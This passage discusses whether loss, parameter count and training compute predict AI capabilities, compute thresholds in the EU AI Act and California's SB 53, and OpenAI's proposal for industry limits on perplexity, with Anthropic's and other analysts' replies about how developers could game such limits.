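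Someone forecasting from loss alone would have expected little progress up to 2025, or would have missed the jump in 2026 by extending the loss trend. Parameter count affects scores mainly through loss, so forecasts based on size have the same two problems.

The size of the 2026 jump is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models. Even an exact forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to determine what the model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

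### Size and training computation in regulation

Lawmakers want a number they can check early, ideally before a developer releases a model. Parameter count plays a small part in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also decide that a model below that line poses such a risk. Annex XIII lists the factors it should consider, starting with number of parameters, training data, computation, benchmark results and number of users, but sets no threshold for parameters.

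A fixed limit on size would be easy to check but easy to avoid, because a developer can train a smaller model on more text and reach the same loss. Thresholds on training computation address this by counting the text as well. But computation depends on active parameters, so it is only loosely related to total size. A developer that trains on 15 trillion tokens passes 10^25 operations at about 110 billion active parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion. The K2 Team's largest model has 379 billion parameters in total but only 23.6 billion active ones, so its pre-training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold of 10^25.

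Better algorithms are a further problem because they let developers build stronger models with the same computation. Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the figure to Kaplan. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

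IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 training operations can miss very capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. He also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

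backslashN sees a wider risk. Some proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors can watch every computer cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, many more clusters may be large enough.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki's essay argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or compress, a very large amount of text, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. Pachocki therefore wants developers to report perplexity, a measure of the model itself, and to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until researchers had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly called for agreed limits,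 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. She reports perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These must be logarithms, because perplexity can't be below 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

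Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Developers could game it, and a cap on pre-training would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has alignment problems of its own.

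Kaplan also argued that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which fits the published estimates that efficiency improves at least severalfold a year. He still described computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need computation to find and test better algorithms.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a developer could game perplexity as a measure. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but a developer could also change the training objective or how the model splits text, and it may not be clear whether that counts as cheating.

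Larsen and colleagues have two larger worries: that developers could keep discovering better training methods during the limit and use them all at once when it ended, and that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the proposal, provided that a neutral third party runs it, because they think even a partial limit would gain time and could be improved later.

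Comparing models from different developers is also hard in practice. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so nobody else can measure a model on the same scale. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. Tan and colleagues' method already solves part of the problem, because it uses newly published text and counts bytes instead of tokens. It would need fresh text regularly, since developers can train on any text once it is public.
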